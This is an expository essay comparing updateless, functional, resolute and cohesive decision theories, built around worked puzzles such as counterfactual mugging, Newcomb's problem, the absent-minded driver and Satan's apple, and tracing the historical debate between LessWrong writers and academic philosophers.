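Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. The copies run the same algorithm on different inputs, so copy 1 has to decide what its own choice implies about copy 2's. Suppose that copy 1 choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A. By symmetry, copy 1 choosing B then implies that copy 2 chooses B, and they get nothing either way. Now suppose that each choice by copy 1 implies the opposite choice by copy 2. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy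 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, has the agent put its input aside and compare complete mappings from inputs to outputs.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two of the policies tie for best. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way, and each then looks up the output for its own number.

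A defender of UDT 1.0 could rightly answer that an agent with the right mathematical intuition would still choose correctly on each input. But whoever builds that intuition into the agent must already have worked out the best policy, which the algorithm was supposed to find.

UDT 1.0 can go wrong even when one policy is plainly better than the rest. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and then asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount after the other result. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks it would probably have asked for $10 after the other result, it does best to ask for $10 now. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and asks for $20 after either result.

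We can compare the two versions with ordinary evidential decision theory. Let *x* be what the agent has observed, and let E(U | …) be expected utility conditional on whatever follows the bar.

- An evidential reasoner picks the act *a* with the highest E(U | *a*, *x*).
- A UDT 1.0 agent picks the act *a* with the highest E(U | S(*x*) = *a*).
- A UDT 1.1 agent picks the policy π with the highest E(U | S = π), and then does π(*x*).

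The evidential reasoner conditions on having observed *x*, but a UDT 1.0 agent never does. In the formula for UDT 1.0, *x* appears only as part of a claim about what the algorithm does with that input. A UDT 1.1 agent does not use *x* until it has chosen a policy, so it has as many plans to compare as a resolute chooser does.

### Three ideas in one theory

In Dai's theory, the agent does not update, uses logical supposition, and relates outputs to worlds evidentially. One can accept any of these three ideas without the others.

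Logical supposition means that the agent treats her choice as the output of a computation and asks what else would be different if that output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both are working, both will display 7336. The paper applies the same idea to a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if they both cooperate and $1,000 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent who supposes that her reasoning could conclude differently must suppose that her twin's would too, so she cooperates. She observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so she can reason this way whether or not she updates.

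This kind of supposition is hard to make precise. A deterministic algorithm has only one possible output for a given input, so it is mathematically impossible for it to return a different one. An agent that could see every consequence of its own code would find a contradiction in supposing otherwise. Dai's agent avoids this because it is uncertain about mathematics, including what its own code will return. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, but regard the difficulty as technical, since people manage to reason about unsettled mathematical claims.

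*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a way to get a similar effect without logical counterfactuals. Its agent treats possible universes as programs that contain the agent, and it does not know which universe it is in or which policy it is running. It then conditions on its own action, as though its choice determined which universe it is in. The agent therefore uses evidential decision theory to choose single actions, rather than whole policies as a UDT 1.1 agent does.

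Yudkowsky and Soares call their own proposal functional decision theory. In their preferred formulation, the agent chooses a policy, as in UDT 1.1, but they disagree with Dai about how an output bears on the rest of the world. Dai's agent conditions on S returning a certain output, which can be evidence about anything correlated with it. A functional decision theorist instead intervenes, by imagining a different output and changing only the things that depend on it.

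The smoking lesion problem illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervening. In this imaginary case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. A simple evidential reasoner won't smoke if smoking would raise her probability of having the lesion by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion does not depend on what her decision function returns. She still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction does depend on what that function returns.

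Soares later recalled that this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author of the 2017 paper. Dai said he found conditioning simpler and more elegant and knew of no compelling argument for the causal approach. The dispute is still open. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* sets out evidential and causal versions of UDT 1.1. The causal version is usually thought to do better in a logical variant of the smoking lesion, but the post argues that the evidential version is clearly preferable in some other problems. One such problem could be a dilemma between twins who reason similarly but not identically, since each twin's choice is good evidence about the other's even if they are not computing the same function.

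The problem of Parfit's hitchhiker shows that refusing to update is a separate matter. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in town, paying does her no further good. *operationalizing fdt* considers agents who either keep or forget the observation that they are in town, and then either condition on their output or intervene on it.

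| | Keeps the observation | Forgets the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the output | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Intervenes on the output | Refuses to pay | Pays |

In this problem, conditioning and intervening give the same result. An agent who knows that she is already in town has no reason to pay under either rule, unless she has committed herself. But an agent who forgets only what depends on her decision would still refuse in counterfactual mugging. Whether she reaches town depends on whether she would pay, but the coin lands tails regardless, so to pay Omega she would also have to forget how it landed.

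### The case for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares make their main argument with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both full. Causal and evidential reasoners who see that both boxes are full take both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people with that policy average $11,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 average about $990,000.

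A causal or evidential reasoner who knew about the game in advance would pay to bind herself to leave the $1,000. An evidential reasoner would even pay for a blindfold, because if she couldn't see the money she would take one box, and the predictor would know it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that binding oneself takes foresight and resources, and that it is better to be an agent who acts as she would have committed to act. McClennen made almost the same complaint about sophisticated choosers. Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately judge decision theories by their results. They ask whether anyone would hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter for fear that she would learn the correct theory and end up poorer.

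In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that results of this kind measure rationality. An agent who sees two full boxes is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both, so Schwarz holds that taking both is rational, even though most people who would do so leave with only $1,000. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can invent a problem that rewards a silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor gives the million to anyone who would leave the $1,000, however she reaches that decision.

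Another argument concerns self-endorsement. A decision rule is self-endorsing if an agent using it would keep it when offered a free chance to change. Dai has suggested that sophisticated choice lacks this property. Before Omega reveals how the coin landed, a sophisticated chooser would turn herself into someone who pays after tails, if she could. An updateless agent already pays after tails, so she has no reason to change. This is awkward for the sophisticated chooser, but she can answer that she may benefit from becoming a certain kind of agent even if not every act of that agent is rational.

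LessWrong users have also discussed a symmetric version of the mugging. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. However the coin lands, someone who always pays gains $9,900 and someone who always refuses gains nothing. The policy of paying is much easier to defend here than in Nesov's version, because the payer profits in the actual world, whereas in Nesov's version she loses $100 after tails. But an evidential reasoner who has updated on the coin may also pay in the symmetric case, since her paying after heads is good evidence that she would have paid after tails. The case therefore mainly supports taking into account the link between what an agent does after one result and what she would have done after the other, and gives less support to refusing to update.

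### Learning without updating

Dai argued in 2009 that an updateless agent can still learn, despite its name, using the example of an urn that contains five red and five white balls. An algorithm sees the balls drawn one at a time, without replacement. Before each draw, it states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that appears.

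If the first ball is red, S receives the history "red" as its input. It still considers every order in which the balls might have been drawn, but its answer to this input affects the score only in the orders that begin with red. In four-ninths of those, the second ball is also red, so the answer with the best average score is 4/9. After two red balls, the best answer is 3/8. An agent who conditionalizes would give the same answers. The best policy and the best response to the evidence coincide here because S's answer to one history does not affect its score after any other, as is also true of Maya's envelopes without a predictor.

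An updateless agent uses its observations in counterfactual mugging too, since it has to see that Omega is asking for money before it can pay. Yudkowsky answers the charge of willful ignorance by describing learning as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted on that branch. He thinks updatelessness is what keeps information from harming an agent, and that an updateless agent "should never need to remain ignorant of anything" unless some other agent perversely punishes it for what it has learned.

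The critic Yudkowsky was replying to accepted all this but saw a drawback in relying on the prior. An updateless agent has to judge from its prior whether to let a later action depend on certain information. If it lets the action depend on what a rival does, it can respond well to the rival, but the rival may exploit this by making a threat first. If it ignores what the rival does, it may stick to a demand that the rival will never accept. Two updateless agents with different priors could adopt policies that clash, and neither would change its policy when it saw the clash coming unless its prior had led it to plan for that. An agent faces a similar problem in deciding whether to be updateless about the results of its own calculations.

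### Dai's doubts and Demski's defense

By 2023, Dai himself had come to doubt whether updateless decision theory was a step in the right direction. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai 2023), he recalls that it once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a twin, and the puzzles about reasoning from one's own existence that had first led him to the theory. But it also raised new problems, and as far as he knew, most of them were still wide open.

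One of these problems is that the utility function in Dai's theory is fixed and covers every world-program, so an agent cannot start caring only about the branch it turns out to be on. People seem to do this. When Maya sees tails, she cares about her $100 and has little interest in a $10,000 prize in a world that never came about. An updateless theorist has to say either that she is mistaken or that her preferences are unsuited to the theory. Another problem is that people, unlike Dai's agent, cannot read their own source code and reason mathematically about whose decisions match theirs, and it is unclear how they should estimate such links.

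Dai also describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal reasoners, who meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma once. No agent knows which kind it is playing against. Suppose a tenth of the population are causal reasoners and the payoffs are those of the twin case. The updateless agents cooperate, since they mostly meet agents who decide as they do, and they average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. The causal reasoners defect and average 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. This weakens the argument from results, because the causal reasoners end up richer and have no wish to become updateless. One commenter answered that it is always profitable to have others wrongly believe that you will decide as they do, which explains the causal reasoners' advantage but doesn't remove it.

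In 2024, Dai wrote that he no longer fully endorsed the theory, though he still preferred it to any other specific approach he knew. He hoped that his future self would follow it only if he then judged it to be right, and he was firmly against building it into AI systems that would keep using it forever. But in the same exchange he made a point in its favor. If Maya cares only about the real world, her later self knows more than her earlier self about which world that is, so it is strange that the earlier self wants to overrule the later one. The other participant did not find this strange, because Maya's incentives change. Before the toss, being someone who will pay gives her a chance of $10,000, and once the coin has landed tails, that chance is gone.

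Abram Demski, who has worked on formal versions of updateless decision theory, has recently defended it without claiming that it is the final answer. He denies that the dispute can be settled by saying that updateless theorists are asking which policy is best, while causal and evidential theorists are asking which act is best. He distinguishes a decision point from a decision problem. A decision point consists of an agent's beliefs and preferences at one moment and the acts available to her. A decision problem takes a decision procedure as input, applies it at one or more decision points, and determines what happens as a result. We can then run different procedures through the same problem and compare how well they do on average.

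Demski adds that such a comparison is fair only if the beliefs given to the agent match what happens, and he considers more than one way to define a match. On a looser definition, Omega may consult the procedure about a coin landing tails even when the coin landed heads. Counterfactual mugging then counts as a fair problem, and the procedure that pays does best. On a stricter definition, an agent whom Omega only imagines must allow that she might be imaginary. Maya could then have a reason to pay even after updating, since she might be the Maya in Omega's prediction, whose answer decides whether the real one gets $10,000. Demski leans toward the looser definition because it covers more problems, though he thinks he might decide that the two are equally general.

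This defense is weakest in its standard of comparison. A procedure that maximizes expected utility under the prior will do best on average under that same prior, so anyone who accepts Demski's way of scoring has already accepted most of his conclusion. He does give an independent reason for it, arguing that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose and that good advice should not set some of those decisions against others. He also admits that an updateless agent needs a prior as well as her present beliefs, and that the decision problem does not supply one, whereas a causal or evidential reasoner needs only her present beliefs.

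Demski has also sketched a more permissive theory, in which an agent can be uncertain about what she ultimately cares about. If Maya cares only about what happens in the real world, she finds out which outcomes matter to her when she learns how the coin landed, and she may keep her $100.

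## Was resolute choice a forerunner?

McClennen's book came out nineteen years before Dai described updateless decision theory. It could be a forerunner because it already contained the later theory's main idea, or because Dai got the idea from it, perhaps through other writers. The two claims need separate evidence, since people can arrive at the same idea independently. Some arguments and puzzles from the 1980s to 2010 help assess the first claim because they lie partway between the two theories.

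### Cooperating with someone who can read you

In the 1980s, Gauthier and McClennen both argued that it can be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if other people can read your reasoning. Suppose Maya plays for the same stakes as the twins did, but against Omar, who does not reason as she does. He cooperates if he expects her to cooperate, and defects otherwise. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with Omar as the predictor and his cooperation as the million dollars, so Maya can expect to do better by cooperating if he reads her even slightly better than chance. A causal decision theorist will object, as before, that whatever Omar has decided, she gets $1,000 more by defecting.

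Gauthier responded by assessing dispositions instead of single acts. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes his test, under which a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. This is close to Dai's comparison of whole policies, but it doesn't specify when she forms the expectation. In counterfactual mugging, a disposition to pay passes the test before the toss and fails it once Maya knows that the coin landed tails. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't reveal this ambiguity, because a cooperator whose disposition others can detect benefits from it in the actual world.

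McClennen's argument also depends on gains that people actually receive. As Lotito explains, McClennen counted a pair of strategies as optimal if there is no other way of interacting that both players would prefer. Suppose Omar moves first and Maya sees what he did. If he cooperates, she can collect $1,001,000 by defecting, but if he expects this, he will defect and they will get $1,000 each. If Omar knows that Maya is resolute and will return his cooperation, he will cooperate and they will get $1,000,000 each. Both players gain, and Maya's later self is better off than if Omar had not trusted her. In counterfactual mugging, Maya's later self gains nothing by paying, so McClennen's condition that her earlier and later selves both gain gives her no reason to pay.

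Greene groups Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham together because all three tie rationality closely to success. He compares their approach to an experiment whose result depends on what the experimenter varies. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does better if only the act varies, but taking one does better if the decision theory people use varies and accurate predictions change with it. McClennen called his book "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability", and Yudkowsky and Soares later judged theories by much the same standard. People who share this standard can still reach different theories, because the result also depends on the standpoint from which they measure success.

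### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver whose best plan seems to become a mistake once he is on the road, even though his tastes do not change, he maximizes expected utility, and nobody is predicting him. He will come to two intersections that look the same, and at each he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He can't carry out a plan to go straight on at the first and leave at the second, so the best he can do is continue with the same probability *p* at each intersection.

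At the start, a plan is worth

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he always continued, he would get only 1.

Now he sees an intersection. Under his plan, three trips take him to the first intersection three times and to the second about twice, so he might reasonably put the probability that this is the first one at 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein had him average over the two possibilities:

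0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (*p* + 4(1 − *p*))

This expression is highest at *p* = 1/3, so he seems to have a reason to leave more often than he planned. But a driver who always used *p* = 1/3 would average only 1 per trip. If he kept adjusting his belief to his new habits until the two matched, he would settle on *p* = 4/9, which averages about 1.19, still less than the plan gives him.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver has different things to consider at the two stages, but no inconsistency follows. They argued that he can decide only what to do at the intersection in front of him, and must take his behavior at the other as given. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other. If he is at the first intersection, continuing is worth 2 and leaving is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. Weighted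 by the probabilities that he is at the first or the second, 0.6 and 0.4, both options are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein's formula is wrong because it changes what he does at both intersections while holding fixed his belief about which one he has reached.

People still disagree about the puzzle. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, recommend continuing with a probability of about 0.53. Their driver is uncertain about where his trip will end and what time it is, and they argue that only their answer protects him from a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Their calculation counts a trip past both intersections twice, once for each time at which he might be deciding. A commenter on LessWrong had already worked out the same figure and rejected it as a guide to driving. The calculation would be right for bets offered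 separately at each intersection, but the driver gets only one payoff per trip. Judged from the start of the trip, continuing with probability 0.53 has an expected payoff of about 1.28.

That comment appears under a post by Dai (2009), also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, published a month after his first account of updateless decision theory. His algorithm finds the plan with the best average over whole trips and leaves the road on a third of the possible random inputs. Dai asked why Aumann and his co-authors had not let the driver remember the best plan, or recompute it, at each intersection. A commenter on another LessWrong post, Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, thought Dai had misread them. In the commenter's view, they had accepted the plan and were showing how someone who insists on reasoning while on the road can reach the same answer.

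Dai's two suggestions correspond to resolute choice and updateless decision theory. A resolute driver remembers his plan and follows it, while an updateless driver works it out again as if he were still at the start. Both continue with probability 2/3. LessWrong's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's poor memory is enough to link his two choices, without Omega.

But this agreement doesn't test the most contentious part of Dai's theory, which is giving weight to an outcome that the agent knows did not happen, as Maya does when she pays Omega. An updateless driver never has to do this, because he was certain to see an intersection, and seeing one rules out none of the ways his trip might end.

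### Cohesive decision theory

A philosopher came much closer to Dai's theory in 2010, starting from a problem that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece has a utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, and she loses 10 units of utility. One more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each piece seems worth taking whatever she does about the rest. She therefore takes the whole apple, which is worth 1, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would take a large but finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

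Arntzenius and his co-authors blamed Eve's inability to bind herself, not standard decision theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objected that this shows only that she would have done well in a different situation. Her inability would be a good excuse for the theory if every rule led her to disaster in her actual situation, but Meacham constructed a rule that avoids disaster by selecting the acts she would have bound herself to.

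Meacham's rule ranks what he calls comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face, and a decision problem consists of her current probabilities, her current utilities and the acts available to her. The value of a strategy is

CoEU(strategy) = Σ P₀(*w* : strategy) × U₀(*w*)

Here *w* ranges over possible worlds, and P₀ and U₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities. She finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it prescribes for her current situation. She can still respond to what she has learned, because the strategy takes her current probabilities as an input.

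The colon in P₀(*w* : strategy) stands for a supposition rule that is left open. In the evidential version, this is the initial probability of *w* conditional on her following the strategy. In the causal version, it reflects what following the strategy would bring about. The evidential version is almost the same as the formula for UDT 1.1, but Dai's agent conditions on the output of an algorithm that a copy or a predictor might also be running.

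The evidential and causal versions disagree about cases with predictors. An evidential cohesive agent leaves the $1,000 even when she can see that both boxes are full. Meacham notes that a causal decision theorist whose choice was predicted before she was born would take both boxes even if she could bind herself, because nothing she does could affect the forecast. A causal cohesive agent would reason the same way. In counterfactual mugging, she will refuse to pay if she thinks her strategy doesn't causally influence Omega's forecast, even though she evaluates her strategies from before the toss.

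Meacham mentions McClennen's and Gauthier's proposals as similar to his own. The difference, he says, is that a cohesive agent needs no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment.

Eve's case shows a disadvantage of choosing without a plan. There is no best number of pieces, since one more always adds a little, so Meacham lets her follow any strategy whose value is close enough to the limit. Cohesive Eve may stop at some point, but the rule doesn't require it. For each piece, at least one permitted strategy accepts it, so if she chooses afresh each time, she could take every piece without breaking the rule. If Eve is resolute and has planned to stop after a hundred pieces, she has to stop there. Remembering a plan can therefore ensure that an agent stops, while recomputing one cannot, unless the agent always breaks ties in the same way, as agents running UDT 1.1 do.

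### The exchange of 2024

Dai once found it curious that academic philosophers had neither adopted nor rediscovered his ideas, and he asked how large their blind spots were. In a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, Sami Petersen asked the same question about LessWrong. He pointed out that academic analogues had existed since the early 1990s and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introductory entry on dynamic choice covered one of them.

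Dai thought this was unfair. He replied that only component ideas had analogues, and that as far as he knew nobody in academia had combined them into one theory before a philosophy journal published work on functional decision theory. He agreed that Meacham's theory seems equivalent to an updateless form of evidential or causal decision theory. It lacks the logical part, in which an agent reasons about herself as an algorithm. He believed he had seen Meacham's paper before and forgotten it, and noted that it came out after his own posts.

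At least one component is older than either theory. Sylvester Kollin, who comments as SMK, pointed out that what Dai calls self-endorsement resembles what philosophers call self-recommendation, a question Brian Skyrms raised in 1982. Meacham uses the idea to criticize both evidential and causal decision theory. With transparent boxes, an agent who always leaves the $1,000 ranks higher by evidential decision theory's own standard than one who follows the theory. Likewise, an Eve who stops after a hundred pieces ranks higher by causal decision theory's standard than one who follows that theory.

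Kollin named cohesive decision theory and resolute choice as academic ideas that look similar to updatelessness, but he considered resolute choice much more permissive than the other two. As he reads it, resolute choice requires only that an agent rank plans in a decision tree as she would if she could settle everything at the start, and then stick to the best one. It doesn't require her to maximize expected utility according to her prior.

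When Rhoda is resolute, she plans to take the sure million and does, which meets both requirements Kollin describes. A cohesive agent with the same utilities would maximize expected utility and gamble. McClennen developed resolute choice to defend agents like Rhoda, so a theory that required her to maximize expected utility would defeat his purpose. Dai's proposal could accommodate her more easily than Meacham's, since Dai called expected utility a placeholder.

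Resolute choice can also leave a decision open when other people are involved. In some of the two-player games Lotito studied, two outcomes are each better for both players than the outcome sophisticated players would reach. McClennen's test of mutual gain does not determine which of the two to pick, and Lotito suggests that the players would have to bargain.

So neither theory contains the other. An updateless agent who adopts a policy at the start and carries it out behaves like a resolute agent who ranks plans the same way. But McClennen's conditions don't imply that ranking. They also don't settle whether a predictor's forecast varies with the plan the agent is considering, which determines what each plan is worth. Updateless theory also covers agents who never adopted a plan, while resolute choice, on most readings, does not.

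### Standpoint and execution

A LessWrong contributor who mapped the combinations of decision theories in 2026 explained that updatelessness fixes the standpoint from which an agent chooses her policy, while resoluteness determines what she does if her later self disagrees with an earlier plan. An agent can have either feature or both, and agents with different features may still act alike in a given decision tree.

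Suppose that Maya first hears about Omega's game after the coin has landed tails, an hour before Omega comes to collect. Using everything she knows, she plans to keep her money. When Omega arrives, she feels tempted to pay but keeps to her plan. She is resolute because she follows the plan, but she is not updateless because she based it on how the coin landed.

Conversely, someone can choose her policy from the earlier standpoint but lack the resolve to carry it out. Meacham admits that, under his theory, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar should go there even if she expects to start drinking, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. She might accept that strategy, walk in, and then give in to temptation.

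An updateless agent who also has resolve uses her prior to choose a policy and carries it out even if she comes to dislike it. Dai's idealized algorithm doesn't need resolve. It evaluates its options with the same prior and utility function on every input, so it never forms a later judgment that resolve would have to overrule.

Resolute choice faces a problem because people come to see their options differently after they have made a plan. Bermúdez (2010) describes this as a clash of perspectives. Resolute choice seems compelling when we assess the whole plan, but the agent has to act from a later perspective. An updateless theorist can avoid the clash in an AI by designing it to decide from the perspective of the whole plan. The theorist can also advise a person to decide this way, but cannot assume that the later perspective will stop influencing that person.

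### Where Dai's idea came from

The historical evidence suggests that updateless decision theory did not come from McClennen's work. Dai presented *Towards a New Decision Theory* as a synthesis of ideas from LessWrong with a few of his own, and the post does not mention McClennen or Gauthier. He was responding to discussions then under way on the forum. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's counterfactual mugging to March 2009 and Dai's post to August. Yudkowsky was also working on a related theory that he had not yet published. Nobody appears to have documented any influence of McClennen on Dai.

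Dai also began with different problems from McClennen, who was responding to Hammond's defense of the expected utility axioms. Dai's 2012 *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* includes how to reason when one does not know which of several identical observers one is, how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist, and how to act under uncertainty about mathematics. A comment beneath his original post suggests a rule from the standpoint of an AI's designer. The AI imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write a table of the best output for every input, and returns the output the table would list. This gives authority over the agent's choice to whoever writes the program, whereas McClennen gave it to the agent's own earlier self, who had made a plan.

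People on LessWrong later noticed the resemblance. Chappell argued that the forum's view was Gauthier's position, that one should act on the dispositions one would wish to have, and raised the philosopher Derek Parfit's objections to Gauthier against it. Another post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, describes the forum's approach as something like cooperating with your past self, which is very close to McClennen's account of coordination between an agent's earlier and later selves.

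Resolute choice may still have influenced Dai indirectly. The forum borrowed Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker from academic philosophy, where Gauthier and McClennen had spent years arguing about rational commitment. Some of their reasoning could have reached Dai through those examples without attribution, but nobody has documented this.

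## The view that only the present standpoint counts

Critics who reject both theories think McClennen and Dai made the same mistake. Resolute Rhoda takes her sure million partly because of a prize in a branch that chance has already closed off, and updateless Maya pays Omega because of money she would have received if the coin had landed heads. The critics hold that an agent should take the best of the options she has now, judged by what she now believes and wants.

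### Options that are gone

The critics' main premise is separability, which Hammond used to derive the expected utility axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) applies it to single options, holding that whether an option is rational at a choice point does not depend on any part of the decision tree that the agent cannot reach from there.

This view looks obvious in everyday cases. Suppose Maya turned down a free concert ticket yesterday, and today she can buy one for $5. She may regret yesterday's choice, but now she only has to decide whether the concert is worth $5. Gustafsson has stressed in an online discussion that the point doesn't depend on poor memory. Maya can remember the free ticket and still have no reason to let it affect what she does.

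McClennen complained that defenders of expected utility assume separability instead of showing it. Gustafsson does assume it in his arguments for the axioms, but he also defends it separately, by going through the ways an agent might be resolute and rejecting each one.

Suppose resolute Maya leaves the pub although, all things considered, she wants to stay. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. If the description of each outcome includes everything she cares about, her preference for staying already takes all of it into account. McClennen could say that Maya still benefits from the plan, since one drink is better than the evening at home she would have had without it. But her only options now are leaving and staying, and she prefers to stay.

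Her preferences may instead have changed when she adopted the plan. Gustafsson objects that if an agent has to give up her preferences to avoid trouble, the original ones still seem irrational. That is a fair point about Maya's taste for a second drink, but McClennen was mainly defending Rhoda's way of ranking whole gambles. Rhoda keeps that ranking and gives up only the habit of applying it afresh to whatever part of a gamble remains.

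If the plan instead made Maya unable to stay, adopting it was an act that the original tree did not include. We can add this act to the tree with a penalty, and if the penalty is large enough, she will do better not to adopt the plan. Gustafsson also finds it implausible that planning removes abilities, since Maya could surely still order another drink.

Other versions of resolute choice attribute to her a wish to be steadfast. Gustafsson argues that such a wish belongs among her ordinary preferences, so she must prefer leaving as planned to staying against the plan. But her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and he denies that having adopted it is a reason in itself. He compares caring about having adopted it to caring about a sunk cost. He also rejects a milder rule, on which an agent should keep to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. That rule would not help Maya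 or Rhoda, since both prefer to depart.

Gustafsson acknowledges that he restricts what an agent may rationally prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. His defense therefore does more than repeat separability, but it depends on a claim about what is worth caring about. Rhoda can reply that she cares about how a whole gamble spreads its good and bad results, and that no description of a single final outcome includes this. The comparison with sunk costs is still a problem for her, because the 89% chance of a million is over by the time she chooses.

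Most of these objections do not apply to updateless theory, because Dai's algorithm never acts against its own ranking and has no plan to be faithful to. But paying Omega does violate separability. Updateless Maya can point out that the free ticket is gone whatever she does today, whereas what Omega would have given her after heads depends on whether she pays after tails.

A critic can grant this and still ask why it should matter to Maya. She knows that the coin landed tails, so she is spending $100 to improve an outcome that did not happen. This objection doesn't apply to the pub case, where resolute Maya gets the evening she planned.

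### Earlier and later selves

The philosopher Brian Hedden reaches a similar position by asking what kind of thing can be rational. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes synchronic requirements, which concern how things ought to be at one time, from diachronic requirements, which concern how they ought to be across time. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden (2015) argues that all requirements of rationality are synchronic and apply to a time-slice, which is a person as she is at one moment. He adds that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

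Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference can hold the same range of views without seeming irrational. Hedden attributes this contrast to evidence. The physicists presumably have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists had exactly the same evidence, they would have to agree too. On this explanation, the contrast does not show that people have to agree with their past selves in a way that they do not have to agree with each other.

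In one of Hedden's arguments, a teletransporter in New York scans a woman, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. Hedden thinks we can work out what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe without settling this, because only her present evidence matters.

The 2015 paper is about belief, but a case like this is also awkward for resolute choice. If the woman had resolved to take a sure million, McClennen would have to say whether the duplicate who remembers resolving to do so has inherited the plan. An updateless theorist can avoid the problem because the duplicate runs the same algorithm with the same prior, whoever she is.

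Hedden also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. A past plan can then matter only through its effects on the present, such as a memory of having made it. But this does not exclude updatelessness, because an agent's present mental state can include a prior. Hedden himself replaces the usual rule of conditionalizing one's old beliefs with a rule that conditionalizes a single rational prior on all one's present evidence. Dai's agent could start from the same prior. Hedden and Dai disagree about whether she should conditionalize it before she chooses.

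In his doctoral dissertation, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that an agent's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make at that moment. He describes a hiker at a flooded creek who could in fact get across but doubts it. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes to be fully under her control, and that her options must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. He argues that only decisions meet these conditions, since any longer course of action might go wrong after she has decided on it.

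On this account, a sequence of acts is never an option. Hedden borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist who knows he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He can sign a contract now to give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age, he prefers to donate regardless of what he does at the other. But at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, since the two cancel out.

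The two selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hedden thinks that if neither can control the other, both may donate without either deciding irrationally. But if the young man knew he could bind himself, which for Hedden means causally determining what his older self will do, he would be irrational not to do it.

McClennen can say that the nobleman passes his test for resoluteness, because both selves gain if neither donates. But if the young man has kept his money, the man of 60 still does better by his own standards if he donates, just as Irene does better next week if she abandons her diet. A more promising reply questions the comparison with separate people. Hedden treats it as uncontroversial that separate people can do badly as a group without any of them being irrational. McClennen and Gauthier held that people who can read each other may rationally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and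 Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of psychological twins. For them, dividing an agent into separate selves does not settle whether those selves should cooperate.

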